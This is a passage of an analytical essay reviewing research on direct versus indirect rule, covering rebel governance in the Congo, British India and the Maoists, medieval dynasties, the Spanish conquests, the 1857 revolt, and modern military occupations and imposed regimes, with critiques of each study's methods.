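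Experience is also hard to separate from other changes. In an unbroken spell of control, each extra year in the village is also a later year in the Congo's wars, so when Henn and colleagues adjust for the date, they also remove much of the information about experience. Only groups that survived can be observed after six or seven years. Groups that built their own courts may have been the ones that lasted, in which case groups that kept relying on their chiefs would have dropped out of the data early.

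The villages were not typical either. All of them had a mine or grew a cash crop, so they were worth taxing, and the researchers left out some places that were too dangerous to visit. The Congolese army and police also controlled some villages, but they behaved differently from the rebels. They left village administration to the chief in 77 percent of their spells, although these lasted about seven years on average. A force funded by a national treasury may have less reason to run a village itself than one that has to live off it.

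Henn and colleagues mainly explain which kind of rule the groups chose, not whether it worked. A group that takes over the courts has more power over villagers' disputes, but it may not be more likely to keep control of the village through a bad year.

### Princes, landlords and Maoists

The British in India kept many of their intermediaries for a century or more, so researchers can study what happens when a ruler does not move on to direct rule. Native princes governed about two-fifths of the country under British supervision. In other areas, such as Bengal and Bihar, British officials governed in name but relied on landlords called zamindars to collect the revenue and handle some basic administration.

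Mukherjee (2013), in *Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India*, argues that ruling through landlords and ruling through princes both made later rebellion more likely. Maoist guerrillas failed in the late 1960s but won control of some rural districts in the 1980s and 1990s, with two main strongholds. The northern one, centred on Bihar, lay in the old landlord districts, where Mukherjee blames unequal landholding and a thin bureaucracy. The southern one lay largely in former princely states such as Bastar and Hyderabad, where governments had built few institutions and neglected the tribal population.

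Mukherjee compared districts across India, using Home Ministry data on where the Maoists were in control. He avoided counts of violence because places that rebels hold firmly may be quiet, and because the movement spread well beyond its original bases after its two main factions merged in 2004. Former princely and landlord districts were more likely to have had an insurgency, even after he controlled for terrain, poverty, land inequality and the share of tribal and low-caste people.

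The British may still have left princes in charge of places that were always going to be hard to govern. To deal with this, Mukherjee used instruments, which are factors that pushed the British towards indirect rule in some districts but could not have affected later rebellion in any other way. If those districts had more insurgency a century later, indirect rule is the likely reason.

Mukherjee's first instrument combines wars in Europe with the position of the British frontier in India. A major European war left the British short of money, and he argues that this made them more willing to sign a treaty with a neighbouring ruler than to conquer and administer his land. A district on the frontier during such a war was therefore more likely to keep its prince. Napoleon's campaigns had nothing to do with the character of an Indian district, so the timing should be as good as random.

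The timing may be as good as random, but the case for the frontier is less convincing. An expanding power does not take territory in random order, and the land just beyond its border in a given year may be more hilly, more forested or poorer than the land it already holds. Mukherjee adjusts for several such differences, but a district could also be remote in ways that nobody measured. As with the French railways, whether the comparison is fair depends on why the border was where it was. Kocher and Monteiro conclude more generally that a natural experiment can be no more reliable than the historical research behind it.

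The second instrument comes from a change of policy after the Indian Mutiny of 1857. To win the princes' goodwill, the governor general, Lord Canning, allowed those without sons to adopt heirs. A successor, Sir John Lawrence, then used this policy to turn certain landlord estates in the Central Provinces into princely states. The Mutiny had not reached that area, so Mukherjee regards the conversions as unrelated to the estates' qualities. But Lawrence still had to choose which estates to convert. The estates also went from landlord rule to princely rule, both of which Mukherjee classes as indirect rule. Their later history may therefore be better evidence about the difference between landlords and princes than about the difference between indirect and direct rule.

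In the instrumental-variable estimates, princely rule still increased the chance of insurgency, but the result for landlord rule was not statistically significant in every version. The evidence is therefore stronger for the southern stronghold than for the northern one.

Verghese and Teitelbaum, in *Conquest and Conflict*, also trace the Maoist rebellion to British colonialism, but through the grievances of low-caste and tribal people. In an earlier version, as Mukherjee describes it, they blamed direct rule. He rejects that explanation because the Maoists were also strong in several former princely states. The dispute is partly about how to classify places such as Bihar. Verghese and Teitelbaum count all the British provinces as directly ruled, so they treat Bihar as a case of direct rule that ended in rebellion. Mukherjee counts it as indirect rule because landlords did the governing. Statistical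 methods can't settle the question until both sides classify Bihar the same way.

Bihar resembles what Naseemullah and Staniland call de jure rule, where ordinary law formally applied but local strongmen held power in practice. Mukherjee's classification seems closer to what a peasant there would have experienced, but it makes his theory broader and harder to test, since almost every part of colonial India had powerful intermediaries.

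A separate study, *Frontier Rule and Conflict* (Malik, Mirza and Rehman, 2025), is consistent with Mukherjee's. It compares places on either side of an old colonial border in north-western Pakistan. On one side, the British had restricted access to ordinary courts and given local elites unusual power. Using a grid of 10-by-10-kilometre squares, Malik and colleagues found significantly more violence in modern times on that side. They describe the border as arbitrary, as Ferwerda and Miller did theirs, but if it followed something else that causes violence, such as the edge of the hills, that could explain the difference instead.

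### Early calm and later weakness

At face value, delegation looks useful in the short term and harmful in the long term. Vichy's zone had less resistance within four years, and Kananga's chiefs raised more money within one campaign. In India and Pakistan, places where the British had relied on local elites had more rebellion several generations later.

One explanation connecting the two is that a ruler who can rely on a chief's knowledge and standing has less need to train clerks, build courts or map the land. This saves money every year, but the state never acquires what Mann called infrastructural power. When the prince or landlord loses his position, the state has little to put in his place, and a rebel movement can offer people its own courts and protection. India absorbed the princely states soon after independence in 1947, but the princes had never employed the officials it needed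 to govern there.

The evidence for this connection is indirect, since nobody has followed the same places from early calm to later rebellion in a way that could isolate the cause. The studies also measure control differently, using sabotage, tax payments or the presence of guerrillas. They compare delegated rule with different alternatives too. The French comparison is between Vichy and closer supervision by a foreign army, and the Indian one is between princes and many decades of civil administration.

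Even if the later weakness is real, delegation may not have been a mistake for the British. The Maoists established their strongholds more than thirty years after the British had left, so the harm fell on independent India. A ruler who values each year at 95 percent of the one before gives a loss a century away less than 1 percent of the weight of the same loss today. Only a ruler who expected to be in power for a very long time, or who cared a great deal about his successors, would give up much to avoid it.

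The example of armed groups in eastern Congo suggests how such a ruler might get the early benefit of delegated rule without the later harm. They used the chiefs while they needed them and built their own courts and taxes alongside. The British had the time and knowledge to do the same in India, but they had less reason to, because ruling through the princes was cheap and much of the princes' land yielded little revenue.

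### From a village to a country

None of these rulers was fully dominant. The armed groups could lose a village to a rival within months, so they had reason to collect what they could quickly. In occupied France, people who blew up railway lines in 1944 expected Allied armies to arrive. A ruler whom no outside army could defeat would probably face less resistance under either kind of rule, and the French data can't show whether delegation would still make a difference.

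Field experiments have the opposite limitation. In Kananga, the state could send its own agents to any neighbourhood whose chief refused to cooperate. If it relied on chiefs everywhere and had no agents of its own, the chiefs could jointly stop collecting taxes and demand a larger share. An experiment that assigns neighbourhoods one at a time leaves out this possibility, as does a model with one ruler and one governor.

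The Congo offers a rough comparison between taking over local authority village by village and doing so everywhere at once. Henn and colleagues recount that President Mobutu issued a series of decrees in the late 1960s and early 1970s to abolish customary authority and rule the whole country directly. Although he had an army and a state behind him, resistance was so widespread that he gave up the reforms, though he stayed in power until 1997. Armed groups in North Kivu later had far fewer resources, but they took over chiefs' courts with about ten men per village. None of them tried to take over the courts of every chief in the country in the same year.

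## The historical record of empires and dynasties

Historians know the dates of kings, dynasties and states over about four thousand years, and researchers can analyse those dates much as doctors analyse patients' records. This evidence covers far longer periods than the studies of Kananga or occupied France, but it mostly measures how long someone stayed in power, not how well people obeyed.

### Kings with barons, sultans with slave soldiers

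Medieval European kings recruited soldiers through feudal lords, who supplied armed men in return for land. Many Muslim rulers relied instead on mamluks, soldiers imported as slaves from non-Muslim lands. The feudal lords correspond to what *The Prince* calls barons, and the mamluks to what it calls servants.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long Christian kings and Muslim sultans ruled before 1500. Their reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but the kings' reigns then grew longer relative to the sultans'. The paper attributes the difference to how rulers raised their armies. A sultan with a mamluk army could ignore local notables, whereas a king who needed his barons' men had to bargain with the barons, who gradually gained some control over what he could do.

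Limits on a king's power can help keep him on the throne. A baron who can get a tax withdrawn by bargaining has less reason to kill the king, and anyone who does kill him must then deal with all the other barons, who have castles and men of their own. In a palace guarded by slave soldiers, a plotter may need to win over only the guards. In 1260 the mamluk commander Baybars took part in the murder of Sultan Qutuz of Egypt, a few weeks after the two had beaten a Mongol army together, and became sultan.

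The timing of the change supports this explanation. Western Europe was already largely Christian in the eighth century and the Middle East already had Muslim rulers, so religion alone can't explain a gap that opened later. In the centuries when the gap opened, Turkish and Mongol armies overran much of the Middle East, and many European kingdoms came to prefer the eldest son as heir.

A change in inheritance rules could lengthen reigns without making any king safer from overthrow. Suppose every ruler dies of natural causes at 55. A son who succeeds his father at 25 will reign for 30 years, and a brother who succeeds at 45 will reign for 10. Average reigns would then be three times as long where sons inherit as where brothers do, even though no ruler is overthrown in either case.

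Historians also disagree about what feudalism was and whether the word describes a single system. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, a Broadstreet blog post by an admirer of Blaydes and Chaney's paper, uses this disagreement to show how hard it is for social scientists and historians to work together.

### Sitting kings and new conquerors

Machiavelli thought a kingdom of servants was easier for a conqueror to hold. These results appear to contradict him, but most of the kings in such data inherited their thrones.

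A king whose family has ruled for generations has long-standing bargains with the barons. They know roughly what he will ask of them, and some have married their daughters into his family. A conqueror has just defeated the king who had those bargains. The barons have no reason yet to trust the conqueror's promises, and he owes favours to those who let him in. Their ability to raise men, which can protect an established king, can therefore ruin a new one.

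Conquest affects the data in one way, by ending the losing king's reign. Machiavelli thought France was easier to invade than the sultan's realm, which by itself should have made European reigns shorter. If he was right, European kings' greater safety from other dangers must have more than offset this.

To test his theory properly, researchers would have to list conquests, classify each conquered society without knowing what happened next, and then record how long the conqueror kept it. The lengths of kings' reigns can't substitute for this.

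The mamluk state is one such case. The Ottoman sultan Selim I destroyed its armies in 1516 and 1517, a few years after Machiavelli wrote *The Prince*, and Egypt remained Ottoman, at least in name, for almost four centuries, as Machiavelli would have predicted for a kingdom of servants. He also thought that such servants were hard to corrupt, but the mamluk governor of Aleppo, Khayr Bey, deserted to the Ottomans in the decisive battle in Syria. Selim rewarded him by making him governor of Egypt. In the early years, the sultan's own appointee was at least as dangerous as the people he governed. In 1524 a later Ottoman governor declared himself sultan in Cairo, and loyal forces had to remove him.

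### Safe emperors and strong states

A ruler can also reign for a long time over a state that does very little. Wang's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* finds that from the seventh century to the twentieth, the Chinese state was often strong when reigns were short and weak when they were long. He calls the underlying trade-off the sovereign's dilemma, in which an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to overthrow the ruler.

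In Wang's explanation, an official's support for national taxes depends on where his relatives live. An official whose family lives in one county can protect them with a local militia, and may resent paying for anything more. If his children have married into families all over the empire, he needs a national army and roads, so he has reason to support the taxes that fund them. But those marriages also connect him to the other leading officials, and in-laws can plot together more easily than strangers.

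In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Wang measures how far a single marriage network connected the major officials and how widely their marriage ties were spread. He compares these with tax revenue per head, the average length of emperors' reigns and the frequency of palace coups. His main example of a strong state with insecure rulers is the Tang dynasty (618–907). According to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, the elite deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors. Yet the Tang is known as a glorious age, when China accounted for about a quarter of the world economy.

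The late Tang is an awkward example, however. After the general An Lushan rebelled in 755, several military governors in the north-east kept their own taxes and passed their posts to their sons, which usually indicates a weak state. Palace eunuchs also commanded the emperor's guard army, and in the ninth century they killed or enthroned several emperors. The eunuchs were servants who controlled the soldiers nearest the emperor, so their coups resemble mamluk coups at least as much as plots by aristocratic in-laws.

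The pattern over many centuries has other possible causes. China's population grew enormously, which can reduce tax per head without the state becoming weaker. Two emperors of the last dynasty, Kangxi and Qianlong, each reigned for about sixty years, and Kangxi came to the throne as a small child. Jonathon Sine, in a thread about the book, accepts that elite networks mattered but is not persuaded that China's rulers faced the dilemma.

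If the dilemma is real, dominance makes it easier to resolve in the ruler's favour. An emperor with powerful neighbours needs a large army, so he has to tolerate the elite that can provide it. A ruler with no rivals can divide his officials and accept lower revenue. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a column on Wang's argument, similarly suggests that leaders of developing countries today may endanger themselves by building a stronger state.

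### Do states weaken with age?

States usually outlast the people who run them. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used a database of 324 states that existed between about 2000 BC and AD 1800 to estimate how a premodern state's risk of ending changed with age. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), they left out the most recent states partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently.

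A state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports a similar pattern for states in Europe, the early Americas and China, though Chinese dynasties seem to have had an upper limit of about 300 years. The website Resilience reports similar results from a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 societies.

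Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, said that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the condition of the society they strike. The earlier example of fifty local authorities shows how much this could matter. If each authority has a 3 percent chance of revolting in a year with a bad harvest, a ruler who can put down four revolts at once has less than a 2 percent chance of losing control that year. If each authority's chance of revolting has risen to 10 percent over the generations, he will more likely than not lose control after the same harvest.

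Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might weaken, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract too much from the population. Their data can't show which of these was the cause. Myerson's suggestion that officials whose rewards are postponed gradually become an aristocracy would also fit their data.

The early rise in risk might come from gaps in the records rather than from the states themselves. Small states that lasted only a few years are less likely to appear in any chronicle, so a database will contain too few of them and make young states look safer than they were. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that every state has a constant 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, and that historians know of every state that lasted 200 years, half of those that lasted 100, and so on in proportion. The surviving records would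 then show the following risks.

| Age of the state | True yearly risk | Yearly risk in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 300 years | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The recorded risk rises for two centuries and then levels off, roughly as Scheffer and colleagues found. The example exaggerates for medieval Europe, where historians have surely heard of more than half of the century-old states, but it is more plausible for the second millennium BC. Agreement between the two databases doesn't rule out such an effect, since both depend on surviving evidence.

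The levelling off could also occur because some states are fragile from the start. Most of those would be gone after two centuries, and the sturdier ones that remain would lower the average risk, even if each of them were getting weaker.

The meaning of the risk curve also depends on what counts as the end of a state. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that works on the main database, describes a plan to code whether each state ended in collapse, transformation, conquest or a change of dynasty. A new dynasty might keep a provincial judge in his post, while a collapse might leave nobody to enforce his rulings. The curve is therefore better evidence of a ruling family's own prospects than of whether local authorities will go on obeying some central ruler.

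### Why conquerors kept local rulers

These data don't show why conquerors choose to govern through local rulers. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, by the political scientist John Gerring and colleagues, argues that an important reason is how centralised the conquered society already was, with more centralised societies being governed more indirectly. If a kingdom already has a working tax office and courts, the conqueror only has to take control at the top. In a region of independent villages, he has nobody to hand the job to, so he has to send his own officials or create local rulers.

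Machiavelli imagined a conqueror who kills the royal family of a centralised kingdom. Gerring and colleagues' theory explains why he might prefer to keep the king and give him orders, since he then has to supervise one man instead of several hundred. But the theory is only about what conquerors choose, and this convenient choice may still be dangerous because the king can stop the whole administration at once.

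Gerring and colleagues tested the theory on colonial empires and present-day countries. For British colonies, one available measure of indirect rule is the share of court cases that went to customary courts rather than British ones. This measure gives each colony a single figure, which hides differences within the colony. In Nigeria, for example, the British governed the north through powerful Muslim emirs but had to create warrant chiefs in the south-east.

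Naseemullah and Staniland put more weight on the conqueror's limited means of coercion, arguing that the British often delegated because they lacked the money and soldiers to do anything else. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a ruler becomes stronger but his society stays the same. He should now take over if he had delegated because he was weak, but he may leave the local institutions alone if he had delegated because they worked well.

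Britain and France colonised neighbouring parts of Africa at about the same time, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the conqueror's habits from those of local conditions. In a 2020 study summarised by the African Economic History Network, Carl Müller-Crepon found that French colonisation ended the ruling lines of seven out of ten precolonial states, twice the proportion under Britain. Using local administrative data from eight British colonies, he also found that the British put less effort into administration and gave more power to local rulers where centralised institutions already existed, as Gerring and colleagues would expect.

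In the French colonies, Müller-Crepon found no such pattern. He points out that the French followed a standard administrative plan, had more administrative resources and believed in remaking colonial society along republican lines. So a conqueror can rule indirectly where local institutions are strong, but may choose not to. Conquerors also didn't pick their colonies at random, and a royal line could formally survive after its king had lost most of his power.

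Some of the local rulers the British kept in Africa had limited power. *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) covers 463 local government units in British Africa. Many African communities had limited their rulers' power before colonisation, and the British largely left those limits in place because they had little money to change them. Where they did make changes, they usually enlarged councils. *Councils and Indirect Rule in British Africa* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) found that councils with independent powers were widespread and reflected precolonial precedents, though they did not simply continue them. The British therefore sometimes dealt with groups, which are harder to bribe or intimidate than one chief.

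A conqueror can also keep an institution and change who controls it. After Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, the Egyptian parliament kept meeting. But *Precolonial Elites and Colonial Redistribution of Political Power* finds, from a dataset of its members, that the colonial authorities shifted seats towards large landowners, whose interests were closest to Britain's. A study that recorded only whether the parliament survived would miss this.

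*Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022) credits British administration with political order across nearly half of Africa, and with half a century of peace in some colonies there. The British achieved this with few officials, but they also faced few neighbours willing to arm a rebel chief, because other European empires held most of the surrounding land. It is hard to tell how much of the peace came from good organisation and how much from the lack of outside help for rebels.

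### Spain in Mexico and Peru

Spain's conquests in the Americas are a good test of Machiavelli's theory because the conquerors took the centres of two empires without enough people to run either. The Aztec empire was a collection of city-states, many of which kept their own rulers and paid tribute. In 1521 Hernán Cortés captured its capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, many of them from the independent state of Tlaxcala. As Machiavelli would have expected, discontented local powers had helped the invader enter.

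Machiavelli would also have expected those powers to turn on Cortés, but Spain kept Mexico for three centuries. The Spaniards left many local lords in office to collect tribute and organise labour, and gave the Tlaxcalans special privileges. A lord who wanted to change sides had no other great power to join. European diseases also killed most of the native population within a century, so the lords had fewer and fewer followers for a revolt.

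Peru was more difficult. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whom they killed the next year. They then put another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, on the throne, expecting him to govern for them. In 1536 he escaped and besieged Cuzco, the former capital, with a huge army. The Spaniards survived, partly because peoples the Incas had conquered fought alongside them, but Manco's family held out in the mountains until 1572. Ruling through a puppet emperor saved Pizarro much work at first, but Manco was also the one man whom people all over the old empire might follow.

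Hereditary lords called kurakas ranked below the Inca royal family, and the Spaniards continued to use them for more than two centuries. This worked most of the time, but in 1780, after Spain had raised taxes and added customs posts, a kuraka who took the name Túpac Amaru II led the largest revolt in the history of the colony. Many other kurakas fought for the Crown and were important in defeating him.

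The conquerors were a more immediate danger to the Crown than most native lords. Early on, the king gave many of them an encomienda, the right to collect tribute and labour from a group of native people. Encomienda holders were intermediaries who lived far from the king and had their own armed men. The king's New Laws of 1542 banned new grants and ended existing ones when the holder died. In Peru the holders revolted under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo and killed the viceroy, the king's representative. Officials in Mexico suspended the laws without enforcing them and avoided a rebellion of that size. The Crown restored inheritance in 1545, and its new envoy to Peru then won over enough of Gonzalo's followers to defeat him in 1548.

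The New Laws threatened every encomienda holder at the same time, as a new tax on all fifty provinces would. Spain later took power from the holders more gradually. Garfias and Sellars (2017) studied this change across districts of Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They argue that the Crown needed the holders mainly to control a large native population that might rebel. As disease reduced the population, the danger of rebellion shrank and the Crown could replace the holders with its own officials.

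Falling population would also have made each encomienda less profitable, so the holders may have had less reason to defend them. Both explanations are probably right. Garfias and Sellars found that population loss had a larger effect where the threat of rebellion had been high, which supports their explanation. The effect was also larger where the holders had better ways to make money elsewhere, which suggests that the holders' willingness to leave mattered too. A ruler who wants to replace intermediaries may therefore do well to wait until he needs them less or they have better options.

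The Crown also used the General Indian Court in Mexico City to watch its intermediaries without sending an inspector to every village. Native people could bring complaints there, including against local elites. *Justice as Checks and Balances* (2021) argues that such central courts could help solve the ruler's agency problem. Villagers already knew who was taking too much, and the court gave them a reason to tell the Crown.

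In Myerson's model, a ruler who learns that his official is robbing a town may do nothing, because he can take a share of the money. The Spanish Crown had a reason to act that this model leaves out. Every village that a local magnate controlled made him richer and harder to remove, so ruling in the villagers' favor could make the king safer. This motive would give villagers little protection from abuses that benefited the king.

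### The East India Company and the revolt of 1857

The East India Company, a trading company, used similar methods on princes in India. From the late eighteenth century, it offered many of them protection by treaty. The prince kept his throne and ran his state's internal affairs. In return, he paid for Company troops, gave up his own foreign policy and accepted a British agent, called a Resident, at his court.

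The Company's protection was conditional and partly a threat. Its troops would defend an obedient prince against his neighbours and often against his own subjects, but they were already in his country and could be used against him if he disobeyed. The treaties also restricted direct dealings between princes, which made joint resistance hard to organise. Weingast's two groups had a similar problem when they couldn't exchange messages.

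Residents gathered information from clerks and newswriters, some of whom they paid, and tried to influence the choice of ministers. They also received petitions. In the northern state of Awadh, which supplied many recruits to the Company's Bengal Army, soldiers could ask the Resident to take up their families' land disputes with the prince's government. The Company also guaranteed pensions to some of the prince's relatives and courtiers, who lived at his court but depended on the British for their income.

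Under this arrangement, a prince who could rely on British troops to put down a revolt had less reason to govern in a way that prevented one. The Company then complained of the misgovernment it had helped cause and used it as grounds for taking over. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, whose ruling family had been its ally for decades, showing the other princes that a treaty with the Company might not protect their rule.

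The Company also began to recognise village landholders in place of Awadh's great landlords, the taluqdars. Many taluqdars lost villages but still had forts and armed followers. The soldiers also lost by the annexation, because the Resident could no longer take their complaints to a prince's government.

The revolt began in May 1857 among soldiers at Meerut, who marched to Delhi and declared the old Mughal emperor their leader. Their immediate grievance was a rumour that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would offend Hindus and Muslims. The revolt spread to regiments across northern India within months. The Company had separated the princes from one another but had recruited much of the Bengal Army from the same districts and castes, so its soldiers had relatives and friends in other regiments.

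In Awadh, most of the taluqdars joined the revolt. Many villagers followed them, including some to whom the Company had given taluqdars' land. Hamilton had expected a ruler to win over a baron's followers by treating them better, but here the Company had been trying for only a year. Most of the princes outside Awadh stayed loyal or waited, and several sent troops to help the British. Those whose families the Company had dispossessed had much less to lose. One was the Rani of Jhansi, who became one of the revolt's best-known leaders after the Company refused to accept her adopted son as heir.

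The British had regained control of most of the north by the end of 1858. They then gave many taluqdars their estates back in return for loyalty, and promised the princes not to annex more territory. Parliament took the government of India away from the Company in 1858, but British rule lasted until 1947. French rule in Algeria likewise outlasted the reign of Charles X, who had begun the conquest.

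The pattern of support for the revolt fits better with the಼view that the trouble came from replacing intermediaries while they still had followers than with the view, sometimes put forward, that indirect rule had failed. But direct control over the army did not protect the Company either, since its own paid soldiers started the revolt.

### Few cases and heirless princes

Mexico, Peru and India are only three cases, and the first two are not independent. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, both men served the same king, and the same diseases killed their opponents. If disease explains why Spain could govern through local lords for so long, the second case adds little evidence to the first. The 1857 revolt in India was a single event with many causes, and historians still disagree about their importance.

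Court petitions and Residents' letters also give a partial view, because they record only the complaints someone thought worth making and the plots someone reported. A village that hid part of its harvest every year, or a prince who cheated the Resident, would look obedient in the archives if never caught.

Above all, rulers chose which places to govern directly. That choice depended most on chance in the last years before the revolt, when the Company annexed certain princely states whose rulers died without a natural heir, under a policy called the doctrine of lapse. Whether a prince had a surviving son was largely luck, so the states the Company annexed this way may have been fairly similar to those it left alone.

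Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* uses this kind of policy rule to adjust for the British annexing some places more readily than others. After that adjustment, areas that had been under direct rule had less access to schools, health centres and roads after independence. This seems to conflict with Mukherjee's finding that former princely areas were more likely to have a Maoist insurgency, but a district can have both more schools and an insurgency. Iyer's result concerns how British rule affected the people under it, and offers little evidence about which method kept them obedient. The policy also harmed British control in a way that comparing schools can't measure, because Jhansi, one of the states the Company annexed under it, joined the rebellion of 1857.

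## Modern occupations and imposed governments

In most modern occupations, people agreed that the occupier could win the fighting but argued about what would come next. In February 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand troops". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, answered that it made no sense to need as many soldiers after a war as during it. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, starts from this exchange and examines how often occupiers have got what they wanted.

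### Twenty-four occupations

Edelstein defines an occupation as temporary control by a state that claims no permanent right to the territory and intends from the start to leave. This definition excludes colonies, annexations and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It also excludes German rule in wartime France, because Germany meant to stay. He counts an occupation as a success if it protects the occupier's interests long after the troops have gone, and if the gains justify the money spent, the lives lost and the opportunities given up.

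He judged that seven of the 24 occupations since 1815 that he studied succeeded (29 percent), four had mixed results and thirteen failed (54 percent). According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, his later book covers 26 cases, and its findings are no more encouraging.

An occupation can fail in this sense even if the occupier keeps control. Britain kept troops in Egypt from 1882 until the 1950s, and the United States held the Philippines from 1898 and Haiti for nineteen years. Edelstein classes all three as failures because they were long and expensive and, in Egypt's case, strengthened the nationalism that Britain was trying to contain. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom he cites, considers Egypt a success because Britain kept the Suez Canal. Ferguson's measure is more relevant to whether a dominant power can keep control, and the failure rate of 54 percent is too pessimistic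 for that question.

Edelstein also found that ambitious occupations, which tried to rebuild a country's politics and economy, did better than those that only sought security. Nine of the seventeen ambitious occupations had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven limited ones. This apparent advantage comes entirely from eight ambitious occupations that began between 1943 and 1945, at the end of the Second World War. Only two of the other nine had at least mixed success.

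### A shared enemy

The same few years dominate Edelstein's main finding, which is that occupations succeed when occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy.

| Threat to the occupied territory | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enemy feared by both sides | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No such enemy | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from groups inside the territory | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A shared enemy gives the occupier a reason to keep paying for the occupation and the population a reason to put up with foreign soldiers. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany, recalled that Berliners, surrounded by Soviet forces, thought the Americans could do no wrong, while Germans further west criticised them. Fear of the enemy doesn't have to be well founded to have this effect. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, was grateful to the Americans for keeping the Soviet army out of Hokkaido,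 though Edelstein notes that Stalin had probably given up on Japan already.

All seven cases in the top row date from the end of the Second World War, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Germany and Japan were also industrial countries with trained officials and exhausted populations. The Americans had prepared by teaching future administrators German and Japanese at universities such as Yale.

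Austria is a better comparison. The Soviet Union occupied the east of the country and the Western powers occupied the west, both from 1945 to 1955, and Edelstein judges that people in both parts needed help to rebuild. The Western occupation succeeded and the Soviet one failed. Austrians in the Soviet zone were unlikely to welcome the Soviet army as protection against the Soviet Union. But the Soviets were also extracting reparations, which would have made them unpopular anyway.

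If Edelstein is right, complete dominance removes one of the best aids to holding control, because a ruler who has defeated every rival can no longer offer people protection from them. He can still offer to protect one group from another, but internal threats accompanied failure in five of Edelstein's six cases.

### Promising to leave

Occupied people are also more patient if they believe the occupier will leave. Of 24 occupations, none of the twelve whose promises to leave lacked credibility succeeded, while seven of the other twelve did. But a dominant power struggles to make such a promise believable. By one count, the British government announced its intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907.

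People ignore a fixed withdrawal date if nobody can hold the occupier to it, but if they believe the occupier will keep to the date, its opponents wait for it to leave. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia gave the NATO-led force twelve months, which encouraged the former enemies to prepare to fight again.

Edelstein prefers withdrawal that depends on good behaviour. As the Allied armies moved north through Italy after 1943, they returned areas behind them to Italian administration, provided that people there helped remove fascists and did not resist the troops. Other Italians could see that the Allies kept their side of the bargain. Self-government served here as the reward that quiet provinces receive in the formal models.

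The conditions an occupier sets when it leaves can also give people a reason to cause trouble. When the United States left Cuba in 1902, it reserved the right to return if order broke down. After the Liberals lost the 1905 election to the party in power, they could bring the Americans back by starting a revolt. They revolted in 1906, and American troops returned that year.

The choice between direct and indirect rule mattered less than one might expect. In Germany, Americans initially took over posts from officials with Nazi connections. In Japan, few Americans knew the language, so the occupiers kept the emperor and worked through the existing ministries. Both occupations succeeded. But in Haiti, working through local politicians helped little, because everyone could see that the occupiers had chosen them. Smedley Butler, a US Marine officer, described an election in which the organisers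 found 400 people willing to vote for the approved candidate, announced the poll five minutes before it opened and closed it once they had voted.

### Leaders with two masters

Many victors install a government and leave daily rule to it. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, collected cases of such regime change from two centuries. He found that it makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely and does not make later conflict between the intervening state and its target less likely.

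In a short review, the political scientist James Lee Ray puts the number of cases between 1816 and 2008 at 120. Some interveners replaced only the leader, some also built new institutions, and some restored an earlier regime. Replacing only the leader was especially likely to end badly.

Estimates of how often foreign-imposed regime change is followed by civil war vary with the version of the data. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's extract from a 2011 essay by Downes, states that more than 40 percent of the countries had a civil war within ten years. His book puts the figure nearer a third. Downes and O'Rourke add in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that nearly half of all externally imposed leaders were later removed by force.

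Downes gives two main explanations. One is that the defeated army may scatter instead of surrendering, and its men then have the weapons and training for an insurgency. The other is that an imposed leader has to answer to both the foreign power that installed him and the people he governs, and the two often want different things.

Suppose a policy can lie anywhere from 0, which local authorities want, to 10, which the foreign patron wants. Local authorities revolt if it goes above 4, and the patron abandons the leader if it falls below 6, so no policy keeps him safe. Suppose the patron then gives him money, and each unit he passes on to local authorities raises the highest policy they will accept by one point. By passing on 2 units, he can set the policy at 6 and avoid both revolt and abandonment, but only until the payments stop. A leader in this position could look secure for many years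 and then fall within weeks.

Machiavelli thought that depending on a foreign army would keep a client government loyal. But Downes's argument suggests that the more obviously a leader depends on that army, the less other local authorities respect him, and the more foreign troops he needs.

Interveners also choose these leaders on poor advice. Exiles can still seem to be local authorities long after their followers have turned to someone else. In the 1860s, Mexican conservatives in exile assured Napoleon III of France that their countrymen would welcome an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor. Maximilian arrived owing France the cost of the expedition that put him on the throne. Mexican republicans went on fighting, Napoleon withdrew his troops, and the republicans shot Maximilian in 1867. American officials similarly relied on an exile, Ahmed Chalabi, before the invasion of Iraq.

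### Did the interveners pick hard cases?

Foreign powers rarely overthrow the government of a calm country. If a third of the countries where they did so were heading for civil war anyway, regime change may have caused no additional wars. The same problem affects comparisons of directly and indirectly ruled colonies.

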